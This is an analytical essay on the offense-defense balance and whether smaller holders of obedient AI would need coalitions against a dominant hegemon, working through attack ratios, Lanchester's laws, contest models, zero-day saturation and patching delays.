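# Offense, Defense and Whether Dispersed AI Holders Need to Coordinate

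## What is the offense-defense balance, and why would it decide whether AI holders must cooperate?

The offense-defense balance, a concept from the study of international security, describes how easy it is to carry out a given kind of attack compared with stopping it. The first scholars to use it were thinking of land war. Cannon made castles easier to storm, while trenches and machine guns made ground very hard to take in the First World War. Later authors applied the concept to cyberattacks, and some now apply it to artificial intelligence (AI), where several parties may come to hold powerful systems and not all of them will be peaceful.

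Suppose that many people, firms, communities and states, called holders, each control AI systems that obey them. One holder, the hegemon, is perhaps a state or a large company. It controls far more AI than any other holder and has, or seeks, enough power to impose its will on all of them. Suppose also that the AI systems have no ambitions of their own, so the danger comes from the hegemon. Can the other holders each defend themselves, or do they have to band together?

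*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* weighs hostile AI capable of taking over the world against obedient AI built to stop it, and finds the balance uncertain. It concludes that a threat to humanity's existence could remain even after engineers had solved alignment, the technical problem of making AI do what people intend.

### The argument in two parts

One line of reasoning makes the answer depend on the offense-defense balance. It consists of two conditional claims:

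- If defense is easier than attack, each holder can protect itself against the hegemon with its own resources, so it needs no coalition.
- If attack is easier than defense, no holder can protect itself alone. The hegemon can pick the holders off one at a time, so they must combine or fall.

A coalition here means a group of holders who commit resources to one another's defense. Its members must agree on who contributes what, expose some of their secrets to one another, and give up some freedom of action. They also risk that an ally will leave the burden to them (buck-passing) or drag them into its own wars (chain-ganging). If the first claim is right and defense is easier, holders can avoid these problems by not forming a coalition.

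Neither claim is true by definition. For the first to hold, defense must be easier than offense by a wide enough margin to make up for the hegemon's lead in resources. It must also be easier against every kind of attack that could defeat the holder, since a hegemon that cannot break into a city's computers may still be able to cut off its electricity. And the holder must produce the defense itself, without depending on warnings, parts or repairs that only others can supply, and have it in place before the attack.

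The second claim has its own premises. The hegemon must be willing to attack a holder it could beat. Pooling resources must protect holders better than spending the same resources separately. Holders must also have no easier way to protect themselves, such as a threat of retaliation that a weak holder can make alone.

The theory of war gives the first claim some support. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage, because attacking is difficult and a small stock of arms is enough to deter it. The same intuition underlies the idea that AI holders could protect themselves with few resources. But as attack gets easier, the states' welfare first falls and then rises, so a modest defensive advantage need not bring the benefits of a large one. And because the model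 has only two states, it cannot show whether several weak states would gain by allying.

The closest support for the second claim comes from *Does Offense-Defense Theory Have a Future?* (Lynn-Jones, 2001), which offers two hypotheses about what happens when technology makes attack easy. Alliances should form faster and bind more tightly, because small shifts in power matter more when states can easily turn power into a threat. States should also become larger and fewer, because territory is easy to conquer and only large states survive. If both hypotheses hold for AI holders, some small holders would find allies, but larger neighbors would absorb others.

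People also propose alternatives to a coalition of the many for a world where attack is easy. *Would concentration of power be bad given offense dominant* starts from the same premise and arrives at a monopoly, in which the United States and China take control of the AI supply chain and restrict all future systems to their joint goals. The author sees no reasonable alternative, but worries that everyone else would then live at the whim of two governments. This would hardly help dispersed holders, since they would face two hegemons instead of one. *The polarity problem* is more hopeful about the weak. It considers a world of several superintelligent AI systems, most of which might not serve human interests, and suggests that people could still keep some influence as members of a coalition, as small states often do. That is a reason to think that combining can work, but it doesn't show that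 combining is necessary.

### Putting a number on the balance

The usual starting point is Robert Jervis's 1978 article on the security dilemma, in which one state's efforts to make itself safer leave its neighbors less safe. Jervis says offense has the advantage when it is easier to destroy another state's army and take its land than to defend one's own. He also asks whether a state must spend more or less than one dollar on defense to offset each dollar its opponent spends on forces for attack.

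Later authors expressed the balance as a ratio. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?*, quote Lynn-Jones's 1995 example, in which a state must invest $3 million in a successful offensive against a state that has invested $1 million and stays on the defensive. The balance is then 3:1. Glaser and Kaufmann (1998), in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, prefer to divide the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

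The required attack ratio, or r, generalizes these definitions. It is how many units of resources an attacker must spend to succeed for each unit the defender spends. In the example, r is 3. An attack is defense-dominant when r is above 1 and offense-dominant when r is below 1.

A more exact version follows from the formalism of Garfinkel and Dafoe. Let A be the attacker's investment and D the defender's, and let F(A, D) be the degree of success that the attacker can expect from that pair of investments. Choose a level of success S\* that counts as winning. Then

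r(D) = (the smallest A for which F(A, D) = S\*) ÷ D.

Garfinkel and Dafoe use the inverse ratio, with the defender's investment on top, so that a larger number means an easier attack. Their figure for the $3 million example would be one third.

Writing r this way makes explicit some choices that the simple ratio hides, including the level of success the attacker wants and the size of the defender's investment. A hegemon that wants a one-in-two chance of disabling a holder's systems may need far less than one that wants near certainty, so the same contest can have a low r for the first purpose and a high r for the second. Garfinkel and Dafoe point out that the 1995 definition also assumes that if an attacker's $3 million just overcomes a defender's $1 million, then $6 million just overcomes $2 million. This need not be true. Glaser and Kaufmann avoid the assumption by tying the ratio to what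 the defender has actually deployed, so r can vary with D.

An analyst must also choose the units for measuring investment. Garfinkel and Dafoe allow money, military capabilities or the welfare that each side gives up. Money is easy to count, but the welfare lost often matters more to strategy. If a large company and a small town each spend $1 million on security, the town gives up much more welfare. For AI holders, one could also count computing time, but that leaves out the engineers, buildings and power lines that a defense may need.

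Garfinkel and Dafoe also offer a measure that fixes the ratio of investments and estimates how well the attacker can expect to do. This may suit a holder better, since it has to take the hegemon's lead as given. The holder would ask how likely it is to lose if the hegemon can bring ten times as many resources to bear.

Lynn-Jones imagined finding such numbers through a yearly exercise at a United States Army training center in California. The defending commander gets a fixed sum to buy weapons and troops and must hold a position. The attacking commander gets more and more money, and the two sides repeat the exercise until the attacker wins at a set rate, say 70 or 90 percent of the time. The balance is the sum the attacker needed compared with the defender's. A similar contest with AI could give a defending team a fixed budget of computing time and raise the attackers' budget until they got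 in. This would give a usable value of r for that system and those teams, but the value would not automatically apply to a different system or to an attacker who uses drones.

Military planners also have an old rule of thumb that an attacker needs a 3-to-1 advantage to break through. The rule resembles Lynn-Jones's example, but it compares forces at one point on a front, while r compares the two sides' total spending. An attacker who can choose where to strike may reach 3 to 1 at one spot without spending three times as much overall.

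### Why AI has no single balance

We can say whether AI favors offense or defense only for a particular objective, form of conflict and set of actors. Garfinkel and Dafoe define a balance relative to all three, and a change in any of them can change r.

A hegemon might want to copy a hospital's records, shut down its computers for a week, or control them indefinitely without being discovered. Controlling the computers undetected is presumably much harder than copying the records, even with the same tools. The hegemon might instead try to mislead the staff or seize the building, and each of these contests has its own r. An attack that works on a household also may not work on a bank. A statement such as "r is 4" therefore means little unless we specify the attack, the goal and the parties.

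Lynn-Jones reached a similar view after two decades of argument among scholars of war. He distinguished four kinds of definition. One treats the balance as a product of technology alone, so that it is the same everywhere in the world at any given time. Others add geography, domestic politics or nationalism, and the last makes the balance depend mainly on how skillfully particular states use their forces. He advised scholars to stop looking for a single offense-defense balance and to accept several balances and several theories.

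Two of these disputes matter for AI holders. The worldwide, technological version of the balance assumes that all states can, in principle, get the same inventions and that new weapons spread fairly quickly. But a hegemon may owe its position to its best models not having spread. An analyst can treat a better model as extra resources or as a reason for a lower r, but counting it both ways would exaggerate the hegemon's strength. The balance that matters is also the one between the hegemon and a given holder, because an average across typical pairs could favor defense even if the weakest holders were vulnerable to attack.

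The other dispute is over how broadly to define the balance. Stephen Van Evera, a political scientist, included diplomatic factors along with technology, doctrine and geography. Lynn-Jones reports that critics think so broad a definition makes the theory's main prediction circular, because the theory predicts that war is likelier when conquest is easy, and the balance then simply means the ease of conquest. This problem is even worse when asking whether AI holders need coalitions. If a holder's allies already counted toward its defensive advantage, we could not ask whether that advantage makes allies unnecessary. So r has to describe only what a holder can do with its own resources.

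According to Lynn-Jones, several scholars rejected the theory after they tested whether the balance explains the outcomes of battles and the frequency of wars, and concluded that it does not. This weakens any forecast that AI will bring peace merely because it favors defense. The two-part argument about holders depends on the narrower claim that r affects the resources needed to survive an attack, so it could be sound even if r predicted wars badly. But holders act on what they believe r to be, and Lynn-Jones also notes that states often exaggerate the strength of offense. Holders who made the same mistake would spend resources on coalitions they did not need.

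### Power, surprise and retaliation

The offense-defense balance is most often confused with power, which is the amount of resources each side has. Lynn-Jones describes the balance as the ease with which a state can turn power into threat. The balance can favor one side while power favors the other. With r at 3, defense dominates, but a hegemon that brings ten times the holder's resources to bear still wins. With r at one tenth, attack dominates, and a holder with a fifth of the hegemon's resources could in principle strike the hegemon successfully. When r is below 1, even a coalition needs more resources to defend itself than the hegemon directs against it.

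Who gains by moving first is a separate question. Jervis treated it as a second aspect of the balance, but Glaser and Kaufmann argued for keeping the two apart, and Garfinkel and Dafoe follow them. Unprotected missiles give both sides a reason to fire early, whatever the missiles cost. Similarly, a holder might run excellent defenses from a single data center. Although r could be high against a prepared holder, the hegemon would still gain a great deal by destroying that data center in the first hour. The holder would need backups and early warning against such a surprise attack, and more spending on the same defenses may not help.

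A holder can be safe because an attack would fail, or because the attacker would suffer too much in retaliation. Nuclear weapons are the standard example of safety through retaliation. No state can reliably block a large nuclear attack, so r is very low, yet nuclear powers have not launched such attacks on each other, at least partly because each expects to be destroyed in return. If some AI holders could threaten comparable harm, they might survive in an offense-dominant world without a coalition. They would survive if order among many powers depends mainly on deterring attackers rather than blocking them. The second half of the argument would then fail, even though its description of the balance was correct.

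Whether the argument works for AI therefore depends on several questions. How large must r be before one holder can withstand a hegemon many times its size, and does r stay that large when AI multiplies the efforts of both? The answer may differ for computers, information and physical safety, and a holder has to survive attacks on all three. States have faced versions of this choice for centuries, and they may not have behaved as the theory predicts. Can a holder build its defense alone and in time? And if strong defenses are available to everyone, what stops the hegemon from using them too?

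## How strong must defense be before one holder can stand alone?

A holder weaker than the hegemon needs more than an r above 1. Let H be the resources that the hegemon can bring to bear on the holder, and let d be the resources that the holder puts into its defense. By the definition of r, the hegemon has to spend r × d to succeed, so its attack fails if

r × d > H, which is the same as r > H/d.

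The self-protection threshold is H/d, the ratio of the hegemon's resources to the holder's. A holder with half the hegemon's resources needs r above 2, and one with a thousandth needs r above 1,000.

The rest of this section uses an invented example, not an estimate of how much AI anyone has. The hegemon has 30 units of resources, and 70 other holders have 1 unit each. The hegemon is thirty times as strong as any one of them but owns only 30 percent of the total. A smaller holder is safe alone if r is above 30.

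The threshold depends on how much of its strength each side can use. The hegemon's strength may shrink on the way to a distant target, an effect that military writers call the loss-of-strength gradient. If only a third of its 30 units could reach a holder, that holder would need r above 10. The holder may also have to divide its own strength. If it splits its unit evenly between guarding its computers and guarding its buildings, while the hegemon can attack either one with its full strength, then half a unit faces 30 and the holder needs r above 60 against both kinds of attack. A firm that can spare only a tenth of its resources for security would need r above 300, unless the hegemon can also spare only a tenth, in which case the two reductions cancel out.

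They cancel only if the ratio of resources is all that matters. *Contest Dynamics Between Cooperation and Exploitation* (2025) uses such a model, in which a fighter's chance of winning stays the same when both fighters' resources grow or shrink in proportion. In *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, the economist Jack Hirshleifer considered an alternative in which success depends on the difference between the two sides' commitments. A holder with 1 unit facing 30 would then have the same chance of winning as a holder with 100 units facing 129, since the gap is 29 in both cases. A single value of r cannot describe both contests, but the example keeps r fixed for simplicity.

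### How many allies are enough

Holders who cannot reach the threshold separately may reach it together. Suppose a coalition has c members with d units each, and all of them can use everything they have to defend whichever member the hegemon attacks. The coalition holds if

r × c × d > H.

At r = 3 this takes 11 members, because ten would only match the hegemon's 30 units. At r = 1 it takes 31 members, and at r = 0.5 it takes 61. If r is 30/70 (about 0.43) or lower, even all 70 together fail.

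A coalition can therefore decide the outcome only when r lies between about 0.43 and 30. Above that range no holder needs allies, and below it there are too few allies to help. This changes both halves of the argument, because most of the range in which holders need one another lies above r = 1, where defense is easier than attack, and because combining does not save them where attack is very easy.

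Allies may also deliver less than they have. Some of their equipment may be in the wrong place or useless on another member's systems, and they will want to keep some for themselves. If only half of each ally's resources reach the victim, the victim has its own unit plus half a unit from each ally. At r = 3 the coalition then needs 20 members, and at r = 0.5 even all 70 are too few.

Holders outside the coalition also matter. At r = 3, an 11-member coalition can withstand anything below 33 units, but it leaves 59 outsiders who cannot defend themselves. If the hegemon conquers three of them and keeps all their resources, it has 33 units and can beat the coalition. To withstand a hegemon that has absorbed every outsider, the coalition must satisfy r × c > 30 + (70 − c), or c > 100/(1 + r). At r = 3, that requires at least 26 members.

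| r | Members needed if all aid arrives | Members needed if half of each ally's aid arrives | Members needed if all aid arrives but the hegemon first absorbs every outsider it can |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 31 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| 3 | 11 | 20 | 26 |
| 1 | 31 | 60 | 51 |
| 0.5 | 61 | more than 70 | 67 |
| 0.4 | more than 70 | more than 70 | more than 70 |

*The Strategy of Conquest* (Dziubiński, Goyal and Minarsch, 2017) supports part of this arithmetic. It models rulers who each want more resources, with a network determining which rulers can reach one another. When two of them fight, each side's chance of winning depends on its resources. The winner takes everything the loser had, and the loser is eliminated. In one variant, whenever a ruler gets the chance to attack, the others may form alliances that pool their resources to defend any member.

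In a model where the stronger side nearly always wins and anyone may ally with anyone, one ruler ends up with everything only if it already controls more than half of all resources. The model gives defenders no advantage, so this result corresponds to r = 1. For other values of r, the coalition formula implies that a ruler can beat everyone else combined once its share of all resources reaches r/(1 + r), which is three quarters at r = 3 and one third at r = 0.5.

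The result changes when allies must be linked by an unbroken chain of contacts that does not run through the attacker. Dziubiński and colleagues place the strongest ruler in the middle of a line. With the numbers used here, a hegemon with 30 units would have 29 one-unit holders on each side. The 58 holders together have almost twice its resources, but the two sides cannot help each other, and neither can resist with only 29 units. The hegemon can therefore conquer them all, starting with about a third of the world's resources. A hegemon that controlled the data links or shipping routes between its targets might be in a similar position. The model also pools allies' resources automatically, so no ally can leave the fighting to the rest. Dziubiński and colleagues left a fuller analysis of alliances to later work.

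### When the weakest holders fall first

A holder above the threshold can still become unsafe if other holders are below the threshold. Let r be 31, so that a holder with 1 unit can resist any attack below 31 units and is safe from a hegemon with 30. Suppose two of the 70 holders have only 0.9 units each. They can resist only attacks below 27.9 units, so the hegemon can take them both. If it absorbs their resources without loss, it grows to 30.9 units and then to 31.8. None of the remaining 68 holders can resist an attack of that size, and each one the hegemon takes adds another unit to its strength.

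A small amount of help would have prevented this. Each weak holder needed slightly more than 0.968 units to be safe, so 68 gifts of 0.002 units would have covered both shortfalls. The two could also have defended each other, since together they could have resisted up to 55.8 units. So when r is high, holders may not need a large alliance, but the strong still have a reason to help the weakest reach the threshold.

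The chain of conquests depends on two generous assumptions about the hegemon, that it gets back everything it sends into an attack and that captured resources work as well for it as they did for their owners. If each attack used up the resources sent into it, the hegemon would lose 27.9 units to gain 0.9 and would be left with 3. AI resources probably fall between these two cases. A hegemon can use the same computers again the next day, but a secret way into a victim's software may be useless once the victim notices it.

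Dziubiński and colleagues examine intermediate cases by letting each war destroy a fixed share of the two sides' combined resources. In the example, a hegemon with 30 units that conquers a holder with 0.9 ends up poorer than it began if the war destroys more than about 3 percent of the total. The weakest holders would then be the least attractive targets. In one of the model's cases, rulers with 10 and 9 units sit at the two ends of a line with a small ruler between them, and each war destroys a fifth of the combined resources. If the small ruler has less than about 1.8 units, neither neighbor gains by attacking it, so it becomes a buffer state that keeps the two larger rulers apart.

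The hegemon also needs to be able to attack in sequence. If it had to attack all 70 one-unit holders at once, it could send only about 0.43 units against each, and every holder would survive alone at any r above 0.43. At r = 3 it could take at most ten at a time. The hegemon therefore benefits greatly from concentrating on one victim while the others stay out of the fight. Soldiers, drones and computing time must be divided among targets in this way, but the limit applies less to a malicious program, which the hegemon can copy and send to everyone.

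### What the hegemon loses by fighting one at a time

The threshold determines who wins a fight but not how much strength the winner has left for the next one. The British engineer Frederick Lanchester (1916) showed in *Aircraft in Warfare* that this remaining strength depends on how the two sides do their damage.

When men fight with swords and axes, he argued, each man usually fights one opponent at a time, however many others stand behind them. If the men are equally good fighters, both sides lose about the same number. An army of 1,000 that meets two enemy groups of 500 in turn loses about 500 men beating the first, then faces the second on equal terms. Under this rule, called the linear law, dividing an army in two does not weaken it.

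With guns, many men can fire at a few. Each side then loses men at a rate proportional to the number of enemies still shooting. If x and y are the sizes of the two forces,

dx/dt = −a × y and dy/dt = −b × x,

where a is the effectiveness of each fighter in the y force and b that of each fighter in the x force. It follows from these equations that b × x² − a × y² stays constant throughout the battle. This is the square law: a force's strength equals the effectiveness of each fighter times the square of their number. The army of 1,000 now loses only 134 men against the first 500 and has lost just 293 after beating both groups.

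If the hegemon now fights the 70 holders one at a time, with equal effectiveness on both sides and no captured resources, the outcome depends on which law applies. Under the linear law, each holder destroys one unit before it falls, so the first 30 holders exhaust the hegemon and the other 40 are never attacked. Under the square law, the hegemon starts with a strength of 30², or 900, and each lone holder reduces that by only 1. After 70 fights its strength is 830, which leaves it with √830, or about 28.8, units of resources, so it has lost about 1.2 units while destroying 70.

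If the 70 holders fight together under the square law, they win with about 63 units left, the square root of 70² − 30². They lose less than a tenth of their resources, whereas they would lose everything if they fought separately with the same weapons. Under the linear law they would destroy the hegemon and have 40 units left whether or not they fought together, although the 30 who had to fight first would still have good reason to want allies.

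The square law also makes it harder to make up for smaller numbers with better technology. In Lanchester's example, 500 men with magazine rifles match 1,000 with slower single-shot weapons, which requires each of the 500 to be four times as effective. By the same calculation, a holder with 1 unit matches a hegemon with 30 only if each defending unit is 900 times as effective as each attacking one, compared with 30 times under the linear law. In both cases r is 30, because r measures resources and not the quality of each unit. So a lone holder might need far better defensive tools than an r of 30 suggests.

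Lanchester was careful about the limits of his equations, which leave out training and morale and, because they rest on averages, become unreliable when the numbers are small. A holder's one unit therefore has to represent something like thousands of machines rather than a single soldier. Many real battles probably fall between the two laws, and some analysts use an exponent of 1.5 instead of 1 or 2. With that exponent, the hegemon would finish its 70 separate fights with about 20.7 units left.

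In *Concentration and Asymmetry in Air Combat*, Horwood, MacKay and Price (2014) found that air combat does not obey the square law at the tactical level, although that was the standard hypothesis, and that it works differently for the attacker and the defender. They examined several air campaigns, including the Battle of Britain and the Falklands conflict. Their findings are a reason not to assume that superior numbers will bring a squared advantage in a contest between AI systems. A thousand programs probing one server might resemble massed gunfire, and intruders who each have to get past a separate guard might resemble swordsmen, but both comparisons are guesses.

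### When the stronger side can lose

So far the side with enough resources has always won. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept this as a useful simplification but think it inappropriate in many cases, such as a cyberattack on a country's infrastructure, where success is uncertain and comes in degrees. A standard formula, which Dziubiński and colleagues also use, gives a side with x units facing a side with y units a chance of winning equal to

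x^γ ÷ (x^γ + y^γ).

The exponent γ (gamma) measures how strongly resources affect the outcome. A side with twice its opponent's resources wins about 59 percent of the time if γ is 0.5, 80 percent if it is 2, and 94 percent if it is 4.

Multiplying the holder's resources by r adds a defensive advantage to the formula. If r is exactly at the threshold of 30, the holder survives an attack only half the time. To survive nine times in ten, it would need an r of 90 if γ is 2, or 270 if γ is 1. Even then, the group would not be very safe. If the hegemon could attack each of the 70 holders once, and lost nothing in failed attacks, about seven would fall. The hegemon could then use their resources to beat the others more easily.

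The formula also shows when combining helps. Suppose again that r = 1 and that the hegemon attacks the holders one at a time, absorbing each one it beats and losing everything the first time it is beaten. We can compare its chance of conquering all 70 this way with its chance of winning a single decisive battle against all of them together.

| γ | Chance of beating 70 holders one by one | Chance of beating all 70 together |
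| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.02 percent | 40 percent |
| 1 | 30 percent | 30 percent |
| 2 | 98 percent | 16 percent |

At γ = 2, the coalition cuts the hegemon's chance of winning from near certainty to about one in six. At γ = 1 it makes no difference, and at γ = 0.5 it is a serious mistake. At γ = 0.5, the hegemon will probably win any single fight against a lone holder, but it has at least a one-in-eleven chance of losing each time, so it is very unlikely to win 70 in a row. The holders do better by making it fight them one at a time than by staking everything on one battle. Dziubiński and colleagues prove the general pattern that an attacker prefers to fight two rivals in sequence when γ is above 1 and merged into one when γ is below 1. They assume that a single defeat destroys the merged kingdom. A coalition that could lose a battle and fight on would do better than the figures in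 the last column of the table.

So the claim that holders must combine where attack is easy depends on γ as well as on r. Dziubiński and colleagues found no clear evidence of γ's value in real wars. They cite the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz's view that an army twice the size of its enemy almost never lost, which would put γ well above 1. Economists have tended to assume that γ is 1 or less, but mainly because their models may otherwise have no equilibrium.

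If γ is above 1, the model largely supports the fear that the hegemon will defeat holders one at a time. Without alliances or losses in war, every ruler attacks as soon as it can while three or more remain, and one ruler eventually owns everything that the network connects. An attacker who can reach everyone does best by starting with the poorest and working upward, although attacking a stronger neighbor first may be better if that opens the way to weaker ones. Letting the others act after each conquest did not stop this in any of the cases Dziubiński and colleagues calculated. In the 2021 version of the model, they describe growth that is slow and uncertain at first and then speeds up, which they find consistent with the rise of the First Chinese Empire.

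If γ is below 1, the hegemon may have no reason to attack. At γ = 0.5 and r = 1, a hegemon with 30 units has an 85 percent chance of beating a one-unit holder, but it risks all 30 to gain 1 and would end up with about 26 on average. The holder is then safer than its defenses alone would make it. However, the model assumes that rulers care only about resources. A hegemon that wanted domination for its own sake might accept the gamble.

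## What happens when AI multiplies the effort of attackers and defenders alike?

The examples so far kept r fixed, however much the two sides spent. If r were constant, AI that made every attacker and defender ten times as productive would change nothing, because the ratio of their efforts would stay the same. Garfinkel and Dafoe argue that the outcome often would change, because growth on both sides tends to help the attacker while both sides' efforts are small and the defender once they are large enough.

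F(A, D), which gives the attacker's expected success, is what economists call a contest success function. Garfinkel and Dafoe measure the balance in two ways. The ratio-for-success is the inverse of r, and success-from-a-ratio is the attacker's expected success at a fixed ratio of investments. A rise in either favors the attacker. To see how the balance scales, they track either measure as D grows. They call the scaling offensive-then-defensive if the measure rises at low levels of investment and falls at high ones.

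A wall along a border shows why greater effort on both sides might favor the defender. Half a wall is nearly useless because the attacker can go around it, so a complete wall is much more than twice as good. France's Maginot Line did not cover the Belgian border, apparently in part because of the cost, and the German invasion plan exploited the gap. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it plausible that France would have done notably better if France and Germany had both spent twice as much.

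### Finding every flaw first

Their model of cyberattacks counts zero-days, the software flaws that an attacker knows and the defender does not. Let N be the number of flaws in the defender's systems, and measure effort so that one unit finds one flaw on average until none are left. The number of zero-days the attacker can expect is

min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) ÷ N.

Here min(N, A) is the number of flaws the attacker finds, which cannot exceed N, and the rest of the formula is the share of flaws the defender has missed. Multiplying the two assumes that the searches are independent, so the defender is no more likely to know about a flaw the attacker has found than about any other flaw. The model also assumes that no new flaws appear during the search and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort.

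Suppose a system has 10 flaws and the attacker always spends four times as much as the defender.

| Defender's effort | Attacker's effort | Flaws the attacker finds | Share the defender misses | Expected zero-days |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 4 | 4 | 90% | 3.6 |
| 2.5 | 10 | 10 | 75% | 7.5 |
| 5 | 20 | 10 | 50% | 5 |
| 9 | 36 | 10 | 10% | 1 |
| 10 | 40 | 10 | 0% | 0 |

At first, the attacker gains when both sides' effort grows. Its supply of zero-days peaks at 7.5, when it has found all ten flaws and the defender has found a quarter of them. After that, the attacker has no more flaws to find, and each one the defender finds removes a zero-day. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker has no zero-days left, even if it spends a thousand times as much as the defender.

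This is defensive saturation, and it changes what a weak holder needs. In the earlier example, r was constant, and a holder facing a hegemon thirty times as strong needed r above 30. In the zero-day model, r depends on D. For a hegemon that wants at least one zero-day on average, r is 1.11 when the holder spends 1 unit, because the hegemon has to spend 1.11. If the holder spends 5, the hegemon needs only 2, and r drops to 0.4 (a ratio-for-success of 2.5). At 9 units r is back to 1.11, and above 9 no amount of effort is enough for the hegemon, so r is infinite.

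The holder therefore becomes safe all at once, when it can search its whole system, and the hegemon's size no longer matters after that. If AI makes searching easy enough, even a very weak holder could be safe from this kind of attack without allies. However, the "defender" in the model is everyone who wants the software patched, not a single holder.

A holder must fix almost all of its flaws for growth in effort on both sides to protect it. A holder that has fixed 99 percent of 1,000 flaws still has ten left, and a strong hegemon will find them. The effect also depends on the total number of flaws, which nobody knows in advance. In a system with 10,000 flaws, raising the attacker's effort from 4 to 40 and the defender's from 1 to 10 increases the expected zero-days from about 4 to about 40. The same tenfold growth removes every zero-day from a system with ten flaws.

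Some people at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, think saturation is in sight. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* reports that a single release fixed 271 flaws that the Firefox team had found with an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, an AI model from Anthropic. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic's Mythos* quotes Firefox's chief technology officer as calling the defects "finite" and saying defenders can "finally find them all". He may be right, but knowing how many flaws were found isn't enough to work out how many remain.

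### Soldiers, missiles and drones

Garfinkel and Dafoe find the same pattern in a model of a ground invasion. The attacker can strike anywhere along a front, and the defender doesn't know where. The defender does best to spread its forces evenly, while the attacker packs as many soldiers as it can use into as few points as possible. At each point the attacker needs B times the defender's force to break through, and crowding sets a ceiling, M, on the force that either side can use there. The force that gets through at a point is

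(attacker's force there) − B × (defender's force there),

or zero if this is negative. Adding up all the points gives the attacker's expected success.

Suppose there are ten points, each defending unit can stop two attacking units (B = 2), and the attacker can use at most one unit at any point (M = 1). The defender spreads its army evenly. If each army has 1 unit, the attacker sends its whole army to one point, which is defended by a tenth of a unit, and 0.8 units get through. If each has 3 units, the attacker sends one unit to each of three points, and a total of 1.2 units get through. If each has 5 units, the defender has half a unit at every point and stops the whole attack. The same defense would stop an attacker with 150 units, because the attacker could still use only one unit at each point.

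The Allied landings in Normandy in 1944 fit this description fairly well. The Allies misled the Germans about where they would land, which forced the Germans to spread their troops over many beaches, and the attackers were numerous enough to crowd Sword Beach. Garfinkel and Dafoe suggest that if both sides had had much larger forces, the Germans could have defended every plausible landing site more easily. With much smaller forces, the Allies might not have been able to land enough men to achieve their aims.

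However, a saturated front is less secure than fully patched software. In the example, one unit of attackers and half a unit of defenders wipe each other out, so an attacker with 149 units in reserve could send a second wave through the gap. Patching a flaw, by contrast, protects against every later attempt to use it. Garfinkel and Dafoe's general model has only one round, so it cannot represent successive waves. They expect that more rounds would not usually change the pattern, but they had not explored this in depth. Whether the pattern holds matters a lot when one side has thirty times the other's resources.

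The general model treats any conflict as a contest over an attack surface, the set of routes by which an attack can come. Four conditions are together enough to produce offensive-then-defensive scaling:

- Local defense superiority: an attack achieves almost nothing along a route that the defender covers as fully as possible.
- Gap exploitation: at some lower level of investment, the attacker is likely to cover at least one route much better than the defender does.
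- Defensive saturation: with enough investment, the defender covers every route fully.
- Aggregative success: the whole attack fails if it fails along every route, but achieves something if it succeeds along even one.

Missile defense probably lacks defensive saturation. Garfinkel and Dafoe use a standard model in which a ship fires D interceptors at A incoming missiles and divides them evenly. Each interceptor destroys its target with probability P, and each surviving missile hits the ship with probability Q. The expected number of hits is

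Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A).

Suppose interceptors work 80 percent of the time, every surviving missile hits, and the ship has one interceptor for each missile. Ten missiles then produce 2 hits and a thousand produce 200, so growth on both sides always helps the attacker. To reverse this, the ship would have to fire so many interceptors that they blocked every path through the air. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that it could, because the interceptors would interfere with one another and a ship can carry only a limited number.

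Drones may be different because a defending swarm could hover around its target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn. This makes it easier to imagine drones saturating the airspace. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this outcome plausible but far from certain, and they expect larger swarms to help attackers first.

All these models apply best when AI gives both sides more of what they already have. *Artificial Intelligence, Foresight, and the Offense-Defense Balance* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) distinguishes this quantitative change from qualitative change, which introduces a new form of force. For example, the introduction of dreadnought battleships early in the twentieth century was a qualitative change, while the race between England and Germany to build more of them was quantitative. AI will probably bring both. An entirely new kind of attack would need its own contest success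 function, which nobody can write down in advance.

### New flaws, slow patches and better models

Real systems keep changing while people search them for flaws. Murphy and Stone (2025), in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, note that new features, suppliers' updates and new employees create openings for attackers, and that even security fixes can introduce flaws. Garfinkel and Dafoe accept that defense wins in the long run only if defenders find flaws faster than new ones appear.

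Majumdar and Chavan (2026), in *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security*, prove something similar about attacks on AI systems. If the number of possible attacks is finite, repeated testing and repair will eventually block all of them, provided that testers always have some minimum chance of finding each remaining attack, that repairs work and that later updates do not undo them. If the number keeps growing, defenders will eventually block any particular attack, but at every moment some other attack may be open, and a hegemon could use it.

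*Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (Cosandal, Etcibasi and colleagues, 2026) models the race in more detail. Flaws appear at a steady rate. The defender discovers each one after a random delay and puts it in a queue for patching, while attackers who know of the flaw attract others to it. The average number of exploits per flaw stays finite only if the number of attackers grows more slowly than both the defender's rate of discovery and the patching capacity left over after dealing with new flaws.

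In a numerical example by Cosandal and colleagues, the number of attackers grows at a rate of 0.15, the discovery rate is 0.25, and spare patching capacity is 0.20. Each flaw leads to 34 exploits on average. When the AI capabilities of both sides double, attacker growth rises to 0.55 and spare patching capacity to 1.20, but the discovery rate reaches only 0.50. Most flaws still lead to a limited number of exploits, but the average becomes infinite because the few flaws that stay open unusually long attract enormous numbers of attackers.

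Defense does not catch up later in this example. By the same equations, multiplying both sides' capabilities by the same factor makes the average infinite whenever that factor is above about 1.67. If attackers doubled their capabilities, the defender would have to multiply its own by more than 2.2 to keep up. The result depends on the numbers chosen, and with a starting discovery rate of 0.5, equal growth would not make the average infinite. The average also stays finite in a second version of the model, where attackers gradually lose interest in each flaw. But the example shows that growth on both sides does not necessarily lead to safety.

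Finding a flaw also protects nobody until the fix is installed on the affected machines. Schneier on Security's *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox* (2026) agrees that the technology favors defenders, assuming they can write patches and get them to users quickly. Many cannot, and Murphy and Stone cite a British government finding that only 32 percent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Cosandal and colleagues describe a 2026 campaign in which an attacker used hundreds of AI agents against recently disclosed flaws and needed less than four hours to achieve the first real break-in. AI therefore helps attackers if it speeds up the search for flaws without shortening these delays.

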